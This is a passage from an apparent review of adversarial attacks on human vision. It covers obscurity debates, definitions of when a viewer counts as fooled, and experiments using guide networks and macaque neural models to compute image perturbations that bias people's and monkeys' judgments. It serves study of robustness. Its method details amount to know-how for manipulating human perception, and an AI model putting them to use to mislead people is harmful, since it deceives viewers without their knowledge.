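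Later keyed defenses differ in what they keep secret from the attacker. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a key that the designer can replace by retraining the network. Its threat model allows the attacker to guess or estimate the key but not to see the network's outputs under the correct key, so it assumes that the queries just described are impossible. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), the key is a set of polynomial functions built into the network, and the aim is only that an adversarial example that works on one device should fail on a device with a different key. Taran and colleagues imagined a separate key for every self-driving car. *Sitatapatra* considers separate keys impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars and suggests several dozen families of devices instead, as some makers of pay-television smartcards have done.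 The maker can at least choose the families so that attacks don't carry over between them, whereas nobody chose the differences between people for that purpose.

### Whether obscurity is real protection

Some security researchers think obscurity is useless or harmful, and others think it is an ordinary tool that has been unfairly criticized. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave a classic statement of the first view in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they made open design one of their principles. They argue that if security rests on keys or passwords, many people can review the mechanism without weakening it.

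For a long time this view rested on experience more than on theory. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous model of it. Good and bad hackers decide which systems to search for flaws. The chance that hacker i is the first to find one in a given system depends on skill,

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)]

where sᵢ is the hacker's skill and w is a weight that rises with it. Examining a closed system costs more than examining an open one. Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, because they can sell or exploit it, so they are more willing to pay that cost. Closed systems therefore attract proportionately more bad hackers and are more likely to have their flaws found first by someone who will misuse them. Park and Park prove this for every equilibrium of the model, provided that there are enough hackers and that at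 least some good ones can examine open systems for free. They acknowledge that the proof does not immediately extend to the case where everybody pays a small cost.

In this model, openness helps because good hackers get flaws fixed. A vision scientist who finds a picture that reliably misleads people can publish it, but can't get the flaw fixed. The model therefore gives little reason to think that studying human vision openly makes people safer.

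Another part of Park and Park's analysis does carry over. If many potential attackers each have a small chance of targeting a system, and n are expected to do so, the chance that nobody does is about e⁻ⁿ. That is 0.7 percent for n = 5 and 61 percent for n = 0.5. So if serious attempts on a system are rare, its clean record may only mean that nobody has tried.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, defends relying on obscurity. He points out that a child-proof lock usually has no key. It works because toddlers can't figure out the mechanism, and parents are right to use it. Film studios rely on obscurity too. Every DVD has to carry the key that unlocks it so that players can play it, and the copy protection therefore depends on buyers not knowing where to find the key. When the protection fails, as it does from time to time, the industry changes the system or sues the distributors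 of copying software. Pavlovic thinks security is normally a continuing contest in which an opponent's ignorance is an advantage.

Pavlovic's more interesting argument concerns cryptographers' assumption that an attacker will find any attack that exists. He separates the computation needed to run an attack from the reasoning needed to discover it, since an attack can be trivial to run but extremely hard to find. His example is a system that anyone could break, but only by a method that would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, an unsolved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. The attack very probably exists, but the system could still guard a million dollars, because that is the prize for settling the conjecture.

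Human vision could well be protected in this way, because a misleading picture is easy to show someone but finding it might take decades of neuroscience. Pavlovic concedes that software is usually too easy to reverse-engineer for anyone to rely on the difficulty, but brains have been much harder. Still, there is less reason to be confident about the brain than about his example, where finding the attack is tied to proving that P ≠ NP, which the best mathematicians have tried and failed to do for years. Finding a misleading picture isn't tied in a comparable way to any problem known to be hard, and an attacker may be able to skip the neuroscience by computing the picture on artificial networks.

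### Swire's conditions applied to human vision

Swire tried to work out when each side is right. His 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, begins with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but survivors walk around it and tell their friends. Hiding a defense works best against a first attack, when attackers learn little from it and don't share what they learn. He explains the strength of keys in the same way. Stealing Bob's key does not help anyone read Alice's messages, so an attack on each new victim is like a first attack. Swire also asks whether openness would lead to a better defense. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his 2004 article frames the problem in terms of how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Secrecy makes most sense where disclosure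 helps attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all, which Swire calls the military paradigm.

Whether an attack on human vision is a first attempt depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who has to mislead one guard on one night gets a single try, but someone who can show pictures to millions of people can test thousands of versions and keep the ones that work.

Attackers learn little from each attempt to fool human vision. A person's choice between two labels gives them at most one bit of information, and a picture that fails gives hardly any clue as to why. Swire contrasts a pit, which an intruder discovers by falling in, with a hidden camera, which an intruder may never notice. Human vision is closer to the camera. However, Adam Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who guess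 too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment. For human vision, the estimate would have to include what attackers learn from artificial networks without showing anyone a picture, which may well be most of what they know.

An attack on human vision is easy to share because a picture can be copied perfectly and, if it exploits a common weakness, will work on people the attacker has never met.

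Defenders can warn people about a trick and use software to filter out known pictures, but the visual system itself gets no updates. Research on software flaws suggests why this matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that their finders published in full with flaws whose details they released in a limited way, and finds that full disclosure sped up attacks and spread them to more targets. A London School of Economics blog post describes a comparison of this kind, based on 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, but with full disclosure they started and ended sooner. They presumably ended sooner partly because people repaired the flaws. Disclosing a flaw in human vision might make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

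On balance, Swire's conditions put human vision close to the military paradigm, with the important exception of attackers who can reach large audiences. Ignorance about the brain probably protects people, and more durably than a secret design protects a cipher machine. But that protection comes from the attacker's circumstances and would disappear if engineers reproduced human vision in software, which an attacker could copy, run and reset at will.

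## When a person counts as fooled by an image

An attacker with a perfect simulation of human vision could work out which small changes to a picture alter people's answers. But under one common definition, the new answers are never mistakes. If the correct label for a picture is whatever people say it shows, then people in general can't be wrong about it, and "human vision is robust" is true by definition. Even an attacker who knew everything about the brain could not refute the claim, so a failed attack would not support it.

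### Four standards for a mistake

Calling an answer a mistake means comparing it with some correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had been making three different comparisons. After an attacker turns a picture x into x′, researchers might compare the classifier's answer to x′ with the true label of x′, the true label of x, or the classifier's answer to x. All three comparisons give the same result if the classifier got x right and the alteration didn't change the true label. If an alteration can change the true label, only the first comparison, which Diochnos and colleagues use by default, guarantees that an answer counted as a mistake is wrong for x′.

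People can take the classifier's place, but they usually supply the true labels too. If H(x) is the answer that most people give to picture x, there are at least four possible standards for when a person counts as fooled.

| Standard | Correct answer | Most viewers are wrong if | Can an attacker fool most viewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-image | What most people say about the altered image | H(x′) ≠ H(x′) | Never |
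| Original-image | What most people said about the original | H(x′) ≠ H(x) | Yes |
| Unlimited-time | What most people say about the altered image when they can look as long as they like, H∞(x′) | H(x′) ≠ H∞(x′) | Yes, but only if they are in a hurry |
| Factual | A fact w about the world, such as which animal stood in front of the camera | H(x′) ≠ w | Yes, however long they look |

A single viewer can be wrong under all four standards, because one person can disagree with the majority. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time to decide whether pictures showed a cat or a dog. People chose the wrong animal 13.5 percent of the time for altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the time for control pictures. The majority cannot be wrong under the altered-image standard, because that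 standard defines the correct answer as the majority's own answer to the altered image.

### Why human labels make the claim circular

Diochnos and colleagues note that a classifier identical to the truth has zero adversarial risk and infinite robustness under their default definition. The other definitions can give the same classifier a poor score. Suppose that a rule answers "yes" only if ten particular switches are all on, and that this rule is also the truth. If every switch is set at random, the average number that an attacker must flip to change the answer is

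10/2 + 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5

because about five of the ten are off to begin with. Measured against its own earlier answer, the rule has a robustness of five switches. Measured against the truth about the altered switches, its robustness is infinite, since the truth changes whenever the answer does.

When researchers use human labels as the truth, those labels cannot count as wrong. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) states that the true labelling function "has no adversarial perturbation at any input". The definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) leads to the same result. It counts a change as adversarial only if the change alters the classifier's answer while a reference classifier's answer stays the same. If most people's answer is both the one being tested and the reference, no change can qualify, because the same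 answer would have to change and stay the same.

Diochnos and colleagues also distinguish whether a misclassified picture exists near the original from whether an attacker can find it. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the attacker knows, so it bears on finding the picture. If the definition rules out any such picture, knowing more doesn't help the attacker.

The altered-image standard is still sensible for networks, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to label every altered picture. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes it as usually impossible to measure because those labels are missing, and uses the original label instead. Most tests of networks do the same, which is harmless as long as the alterations are too small to change what the picture shows.

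### The definition used to test people

Elsayed and colleagues needed a definition under which an experiment on people could succeed, so theirs requires a mistake but doesn't require a departure from human judgment or an invisible change. They illustrate the difference between a mistake and a departure from human judgment with a task that has an objective answer, deciding whether a number is prime. A machine for that task should give the right answer rather than the answer a person in a hurry would give. They admit that object recognition is harder, because the real class of an image is philosophically unclear if the image isn't a picture of a real object.

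Tests on people can't require the change to an image to be invisible, because a person who gives a different answer has perceived something different. That person may still not know that the image was altered if they never saw the original. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that most of the literature limits the size of the change, and that fooling people is less surprising if they can see the change. An experimenter could enlarge it until people made the desired mistake. That is a good reason to keep the change small, but it doesn't rule out mistakes caused by a visible change.

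Elsayed and colleagues scored their volunteers by the original-image standard and used the unlimited-time standard as a check. They kept the changes small enough that people with no time limit generally still gave the original label, so they could be confident that they had fooled the hurried viewers and had not turned the picture into something else. Anyone who wants to fool unhurried people can't use this check, and Elsayed and colleagues say that such work will need a better source of truth than human labels.

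### A dog that most viewers call a cat

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) worked with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1. They concentrated on changes with a Euclidean length of up to 30, while two photographs from their source are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 shifts every colour value by about 0.08, or 20 of 255 levels. People still recognize the object after random changes of that length, but an attacker might find a change within the limit that makes most viewers report a cat when shown a photograph of a dog, as Gaziv and colleagues often did.

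Under the altered-image standard, viewers who say "cat" are right, because the attacker has made a picture of a cat. This is plausible, since a painter who reworks a portrait of a dog until everyone sees a cat has painted a cat, even if no cat posed for it. The awkward result is that the few viewers who still say "dog" are wrong under this standard, even though they resisted the attack.

Under the original-image standard, the viewers are wrong, and the best argument for calling them wrong is that networks are judged the same way. Researchers count a network as wrong whenever it abandons the original label, and Gaziv and colleagues scored people and networks by that rule. They also chose a range of budgets in which random changes don't affect people's answers, so the attacker could not simply replace the photograph with another. The best reply is that the rule assumes no change within the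 budget can alter the true label, and the viewers' answers are evidence that this one did. Muthukumar and colleagues give an example in which the size of the change does not determine whether the label still applies. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, all with the same maximum change to any pixel value. Noise, blur and stronger colours leave it a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into something else. They add that robust accuracy, as usually scored, measures whether answers are stable, not whether they are correct.

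Under the unlimited-time standard, whether viewers were fooled depends on what they say after a long look. If they go back to "dog", it is hard to deny that they made a mistake, because they would withdraw the answer themselves. If they still say "cat", the attacker has made a new picture rather than fooled them. Gaziv and colleagues found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation, but 800 milliseconds is far from unlimited. One objection to this standard is that a longer look doesn't correct every error, since some visual illusions persist however long people look. Another is that careful viewers may start answering a different question. Someone who notices odd textures may infer that the picture is a doctored photograph of a dog, even though it still looks like a cat.

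Under the factual standard, the viewers are wrong because a dog stood in front of the camera, whatever they say later. This standard is most persuasive when people use photographs as evidence. An insurer who asks which animal was in the garden does not care what the altered picture resembles. However, Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene. Nobody would blame viewers for failing to name a dog that the attacker had covered with a black square, and a subtler change might remove the same information.

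The purpose of the test should decide between these verdicts. If the test concerns an attacker who wants people to believe something false, the factual standard fits best. If it compares people with networks, using the same standard for both matters most. Scoring a network against the original label, but people against their own answer to the altered picture, guarantees that people will score better.

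### When the network fails to change its answer

A network can also go wrong by keeping its answer when it should change it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as a picture that people label differently after a change within the budget, while the network's answer stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Networks trained to ignore changes of that size still answer 3.

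The cause is a mismatch between the norm and human perception. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different object in a given picture. If engineers train a network to give the same answer for every change up to some size above ε*, it will give that answer even for some pictures in which people see a different object. If they choose a cutoff below ε*, the answer may still vary under larger changes that people consider irrelevant. No cutoff avoids both problems unless the norm ranks pictures as people do. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure of distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. In their example, a change of Euclidean length 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

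The researchers altered digits with an automated attack and asked 40 people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated attack succeeded on 37 percent of the digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, and 88 percent of the handmade alterations succeeded under the same limit.

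They then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of ordinary test digits, no change within this budget could alter its correct answer. On all 100 digits from the automated attack, including those that had not changed people's minds, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but matched people's new labels only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same under changes that, according to people, often alter the right answer.

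If the original image's label counts as correct, the network was right on 96 percent of the digits in the automated attack, while people clearly agreed on a different label for 37 percent of them. By that standard, this network is more robust than human vision. Few researchers would accept that conclusion. The natural objection is that the digits really had changed, which means going back to human labels as the truth.

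Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, takes the mismatch further with large, visible changes. His attack program alters a picture until it turns into coloured noise, while a network still assigns the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network, not used to guide the attack, fell to 48.5 percent accuracy on small colour photographs, and a pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network. If answers are scored against the original label, the attacked network is perfect and people do badly. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such pictures by giving people an extra answer for images they cannot label. Scoring against the original label is reasonable only when the allowed change is small, and the norm alone does not determine how small it must be.

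### Where the attacker's knowledge matters

The altered-image standard already settles whether the majority can be fooled, so Kerckhoffs's principle is relevant only to individuals. An attacker who knew one person's vision in detail might make that person disagree with everyone else.

The original-image standard leaves open how small a change can be and still alter most people's answers. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal here, because Gaziv and colleagues' computed changes altered answers at sizes where random changes did not. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on the smallest change that works, and a better-informed attacker might lower that limit. When large changes are allowed, however, Kerckhoffs's principle adds nothing, because the attacker doesn't need a model of the brain. The researcher with the image editor only needed an idea of what a 5 looks like.

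Under the unlimited-time standard, we can still ask whether an image fools people who have to decide at a glance, such as drivers. Unhurried judgment can't count as fooled because it is itself the standard, which is the same circularity as before.

Only the factual standard puts unhurried people fully at risk of being wrong. Borji leans toward this standard in a 2022 essay that lets experts or accurate physical measurements, but not the average person, determine the truth. If the experts decide by looking at the altered picture, the standard becomes circular again, because their own perception defines the truth they are judged against. Measurement avoids this, as when a ruler shows that two lines are equal although one looks longer. Borji considers such illusions a poor parallel to adversarial examples, partly because they take great skill to create, whereas a single step along the gradient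 can fool a network. But nobody has a gradient for human vision, so illusions may be hard to create because their makers know so little about it, not because people are robust.

An attacker may be able to influence people without causing them to make a mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People tended to choose the version the researchers intended. In some trials the picture showed something else entirely, so neither choice conflicted with its true class and no one was wrong under any of the four standards. Elsayed and colleagues imagine someone altering a politician's photograph to make the politician look less trustworthy. Viewers would have no correct label to get wrong in that case either, but a better-informed attacker could presumably influence their judgment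 more.

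## What attacks on human vision have achieved with partial knowledge

Several groups have attacked human vision with partial knowledge of it, but nobody has done so with full knowledge. All of them ran transfer attacks, with guide networks that ranged from ordinary image classifiers to a network fitted to recordings from a monkey's brain. Changes computed on ordinary classifiers had small effects on people, and the effects were much larger when the guide was more similar to primate vision.

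### Ordinary networks and a brief glance

An attacker who knows nothing about human vision could try images that fool a network, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found little evidence that such images also affect people. People agreed only weakly with networks about what adversarial images showed, and the agreement varied a lot between people and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. When the experimenters controlled for these clues, agreement fell to near chance.

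Elsayed and colleagues adapted their attack to people by computing each change on ten networks at once, to help it transfer, and by putting a model retina in front of each network. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the model retina blurred the outer parts of the picture, based on measurements from macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen. This kept the attack from relying on details that a person could not see.

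The 38 volunteers chose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds before a rapid series of noise patterns replaced it. With so little time, people make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which lets small effects show up in their accuracy. A short display also leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act, and the ten networks had no such connections. The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels, enough for people to notice.

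A change of that size might cause mistakes simply by making the picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned the computed pattern upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the object. On two networks held out for testing, the flipped pattern changed fewer than 1.5 percent of answers, while the unflipped one succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time.

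People made more mistakes with the computed pattern than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who later republished the experiment, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The difference did not appear in everyone. Volunteers could take part with more than one pair of labels, and accuracy was lower with the computed pattern in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and label pair.

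In other trials, neither label was right. For example, volunteers had to answer "dog" or "cat" when shown an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog". The pattern was slightly stronger in these trials, at 40 levels. Volunteers chose the intended label more than half the time for all three pairs, so the pattern did more than degrade the picture. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

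Elsayed and colleagues reported no general effect when people had no time limit, but they tested this only lightly. For a spider image that hurried viewers often mistook for a snake, they relied on an email survey of 13 people. The later version of the experiment without a time limit found slightly more errors with the computed pattern, though some may have occurred because the pattern covered important parts of the object.

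"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" offers two explanations for why unhurried viewers did so well. Feedback connections may make human vision fundamentally more robust when it has time to use them. Or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, and the attack may have missed their weaknesses because the ten networks used to design it had no such connections. The experiment fits both explanations. If the second is right, an attack designed using a network that more closely resembles human vision should succeed against unhurried viewers.

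### Smaller changes and unhurried viewers

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, with a maximum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They knew about as much about human vision as Elsayed's group had. They computed the changes using six ordinary networks, again with retinal blurring. The blurring was the main piece of biology in the attack, but they could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. They also designed the changes to survive rotation, scaling and shifting, because participants viewed the images at home on different screens.

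Participants chose which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a given category. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself could not determine the answer, which made the test more sensitive. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards the picture's true category and the other away from it. In the next, they altered one version towards a wrong category and gave the other a mirror image of the same pattern. In both experiments, people might just have preferred the sharper picture or the more distorted one.

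Another experiment dealt with that objection. The researchers altered one version of a picture towards one wrong category, such as sheep, and the other version towards a different one, such as chair. In alternating blocks, they asked which version looked more like a sheep or which looked more like a chair. Someone who always picked the sharper picture would give the same answer to both questions. Participants' answers shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted.

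Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. Averaged over the four sizes of change, they chose the intended version about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Larger changes had larger effects, but even changes of 2 levels produced a bias. At that size in the sheep-and-chair experiment, participants chose the intended version 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A network that had played no part in computing the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

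The effect at 2 levels was small by the usual statistical measure. Cohen's d, the average bias divided by the spread of participants' scores, was between 0.18 and 0.20. Some of that spread came from chance, because each person made only 96 real choices, or about 24 at each size if the researchers divided them evenly. Pure guessing over 24 choices would spread people's scores by about 10 percentage points. More trials per person would have reduced this spread and raised d without making anyone more biased.

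When participants only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. A bias of 2 percentage points matters little for one viewer, but if a million people each chose once between two such versions, about 20,000 more would pick the intended one than if the change had no effect.

An attacker cannot tell from a network's accuracy how good a guide it will be. The researchers trained one guide from convolutional networks and another from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. The two were almost equally accurate, at 86.3 and 86.6 percent, but when participants compared versions from both, they clearly tended to see the target category in the one from the self-attention guide (d = 0.91). Its changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and people rely heavily on edges and shape.

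### Guides trained on attacked images

Gaziv and colleagues drew more on neuroscientists' findings about primate vision when choosing the networks they used to compute changes to images. Earlier work had found that the internal activity of adversarially trained networks resembles activity in the primate visual cortex more closely than that of ordinary networks does. Changes computed on adversarially trained networks also tend to look meaningful to people, while those computed on ordinary networks look like noise. The researchers did not use people's answers to compute the changes, so they used their knowledge of people only to choose the network.

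The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One was ordinary, and the others were adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and fell into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, the researchers used projected gradient descent to compute nine changes. One was designed to move the classifier's output away from the original category, and each of the other eight to move it towards a particular new category.

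A pool of 119 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons in random positions, with no time limit for the answer. Occasional trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention would get right. If someone presses buttons at random on a fraction γ of trials, their true rate p of choosing a category follows from the measured rate p̂:

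p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction was small. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, participants answered at random on 4.9 percent of trials on average, and at least half had a measured rate of zero.

At a budget of 30, images changed using the guide trained with a budget of 3 led people to stop naming the original category in about 90 percent of reports. When the researchers aimed at a particular new category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. Changes of the same size made using the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. The guide trained with a budget of 1 was much weaker than the one trained with 3, and raising the training budget to 10 brought no further gain.

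Two other comparisons show that the effect came from the direction of the change. Random noise of length 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 percent, which is within measurement uncertainty. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, up to the same budget, left people's choices at baseline.

Tests with random noise had given little evidence that people tolerate all changes of this size. Each picture has 150,528 colour values, so random noise of length 30 typically moves it by only 30/√150,528, or about 0.08, in any particular direction. If a change of length 1 in some direction could alter people's answers, tests with random noise would almost never reveal it.

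The attack worked without carefully selected photographs. People chose the target 51 percent of the time when the attack started from pictures of the same nine categories from other sources, and 55 percent when it started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise raised this to 70 percent, although some of the resulting pictures didn't look convincing. The attack also worked at longer viewing times, so it is less likely that more time would have protected Elsayed's volunteers from every attack.

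### How large a change of 30 is

Attacks on networks with pictures of this size usually have Euclidean budgets of 3 or less, and 3 is also a common budget for adversarial training. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 3 changes each pixel value by about 2 of 255 levels, and one of length 30 by about 20. Ordinary networks fail at budgets well below 3. People are therefore far more robust than ordinary networks to the attacks that anyone has managed to run on people.

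The typical distance between two photographs is about 130, and a completely black picture is about 388 from a completely white one. A length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, which is why blending in a second photograph achieves nothing. Whether viewers who change their answer are wrong depends on how the right answer is defined.

Gaziv and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds, because their guides are imperfect models of the brain and may miss changes that would work. They do not claim that every picture can be changed slightly so that people put it in any category the attacker chooses. The 60 percent figure suggests that small changes cannot move some photographs into some categories, at least with these guides.

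### People compared with a second network

A fair comparison between people and networks would give the attacker the same access to both. No one can run a white-box attack on a person, so Gaziv and colleagues weakened the attack on the network. They computed the image changes on one network, the guide, and trained a second network of the same family from a different random starting point. They then tested people and the second network on the same changed pictures, having used the parameters of neither to compute the changes. To alter the same proportion of answers, the changes typically had to be about twice as large for people as for the second network.

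The second network and the people saw the same pictures, but the attacker knew much more about the network, which had the guide's architecture, training data and training method. People shared none of these. The guide is therefore a very good model of the second network and a much rougher model of a person. When an attacker computes a change on the guide, some of that change will exploit features that the guide relies on and people ignore, so the attacker has to make the whole change larger to compensate.

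A little algebra shows how this affects the factor of two. Let h be the size of change that a fully informed attacker would need against people, and n the size needed against the second network. An attacker who works from the guide needs a larger change in both cases, say a·h for people and b·n for the network, where a and b are at least 1. The experiment measured the ratio of these two sizes:

(a·h) / (b·n) ≈ 2, and therefore h/n ≈ 2b/a

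If the guide were an equally good model of both, a and b would be equal and people really would be twice as robust as the network. If working from the guide handicapped the attacker twice as much against people (a = 2b), people and the network would be equally robust. With invented values of a = 3 and b = 1.2, h/n would be 0.8, so people would be slightly easier to fool than the network.

Attacking the second network directly would measure b, which is probably not far above 1, because changes computed on the adversarially trained guides transferred well to other networks of the same family. Nobody can measure a, but it is very likely larger than b, since a ResNet-50 is unlikely to be a better model of a person than of another ResNet-50. The factor of two therefore very likely overestimates people's advantage, by an unknown amount.

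Two features of the experiment could instead have lowered the factor a. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, although longer viewing made little difference. The researchers also concentrated on the one of their four guides that worked best on people, which makes a lower than it would be for a guide picked at random. Neither seems large enough to offset how closely the second network is related to the guide. The factor also applies only to a network trained to resist changes measured by Euclidean length. An ordinary network would do far worse compared with people.

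*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that adversarially trained networks are incomplete models of people. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people, ten per picture, then chose between the two labels without a time limit.

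The four classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85 to 87 percent of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50 percent, because each picture set two of them against each other with only two possible answers, so exactly one agreed with whatever a person chose. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

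The results for 17 other adversarially trained networks are more informative because these networks had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. But an attacker guided by such a network will sometimes target the wrong features, and is unlikely to find weaknesses that depend on features only people use.

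### An attack fitted to a monkey's neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, used recordings from a living brain to build the model that guided their attack. They recorded 22 neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, while the monkey looked at a few thousand pictures. They then fitted a neural network, ResNet-101, to predict the neurons' responses. On pictures not used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.70 on average.

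For the attack, the researchers changed photographs of human faces until the predicted response of the 22 neurons resembled their typical response to monkey faces. The largest changes had a mean squared error of 100 on pixel values from 0 to 255, equivalent to shifting every pixel value by 10 levels. The mean squared error between an unaltered human face and an unaltered monkey face averaged about 7,000, equivalent to a shift of 84 levels.

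People looked at each face for a full second and decided whether it was human or monkey. They mistook the most heavily altered human faces for monkeys 24 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for unaltered faces. But only four people judged the most heavily altered faces, and the researchers kept only the 40 most accurate of 73 participants for the whole experiment. Two other macaques, which had learned to sort faces on a touchscreen, made the intended mistake 56 and 46 percent of the time.

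To see whether the neural recordings had helped, the researchers also attacked the same network without fitting it to any recordings. Faces altered this way, or by blending, noise or manual editing, fooled people only 2 to 6 percent of the time. This is some of the best evidence that an attacker does better with more knowledge of the target, since the two network attacks used the same photographs, size of change and underlying network. However, only the attack based on neurons included a term that discouraged fine-grained noise, so it may have done better simply because smoother changes work better on people.

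Differences between individual monkeys gave little protection against the attack. The researchers also recorded from other monkeys and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' responses whether the animal was looking at a human or a monkey face. Measured this way, the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time in the monkey whose neurons were used to build the model, and 35 and 38 percent of the time in two others. Knowing one animal's neurons therefore gave no visible advantage against that animal. The attack was based on only 22 neurons and probably exploited weaknesses that macaques share.

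One of the trained monkeys also learned to resist the attack when the researchers rewarded it for giving altered faces their original label. Within a month, the attack's success rate on new faces fell from 48 to 10 percent. Visual judgement can evidently adapt to an attack. But the new faces were altered using the same guide as the training faces, and the researchers did not fit a new model to the monkey after this training, so the attack was never updated to counter what the monkey had learned.

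The experiments measured the size of their changes to images in different ways, so this table puts them on one scale. The first two rows give the largest change to any colour value, and the last two give the change to each value if the budget were spread evenly.

| Experiment | Guide | Size of change, in levels of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks with a model retina | At most 32 | 63 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped pattern |
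| Veerabadran and colleagues | Six ordinary networks | At most 2 | No limit | 52 percent chose the intended version (chance 50) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | About 20 | 200 ms | 90 percent left the original category; 60 percent chose the target (chance 11) |
| Yuan and colleagues | A network fitted to 22 macaque neurons | About 10 | 1 s | 24 percent took a human face for a monkey's (3 percent for unaltered faces) |

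The tasks differ too much for the last column to serve as a ranking. Turning a human face into a monkey's may be easier than turning a dog into a crab, and a lucky guess is more likely with two labels than with nine. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and in those the guides closer to primate vision worked much better. Adversarially trained networks outperformed ordinary ones in 2023, and a network fitted to neurons outperformed the same network without that fitting in 2020.

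### Steering the visual cortex

Since 2025, researchers have been able to control neurons in the monkey visual cortex quite precisely by changing the pictures the monkeys see. They did this to study the brain and perhaps one day treat it. The experiments did not test whether anyone misidentified an object, but an attacker could use their models.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues studied three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 natural pictures. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to about ten recording sites and used it to compute changes to new pictures. Each change was meant to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. On the second day, they showed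 the monkeys the original and changed pictures.

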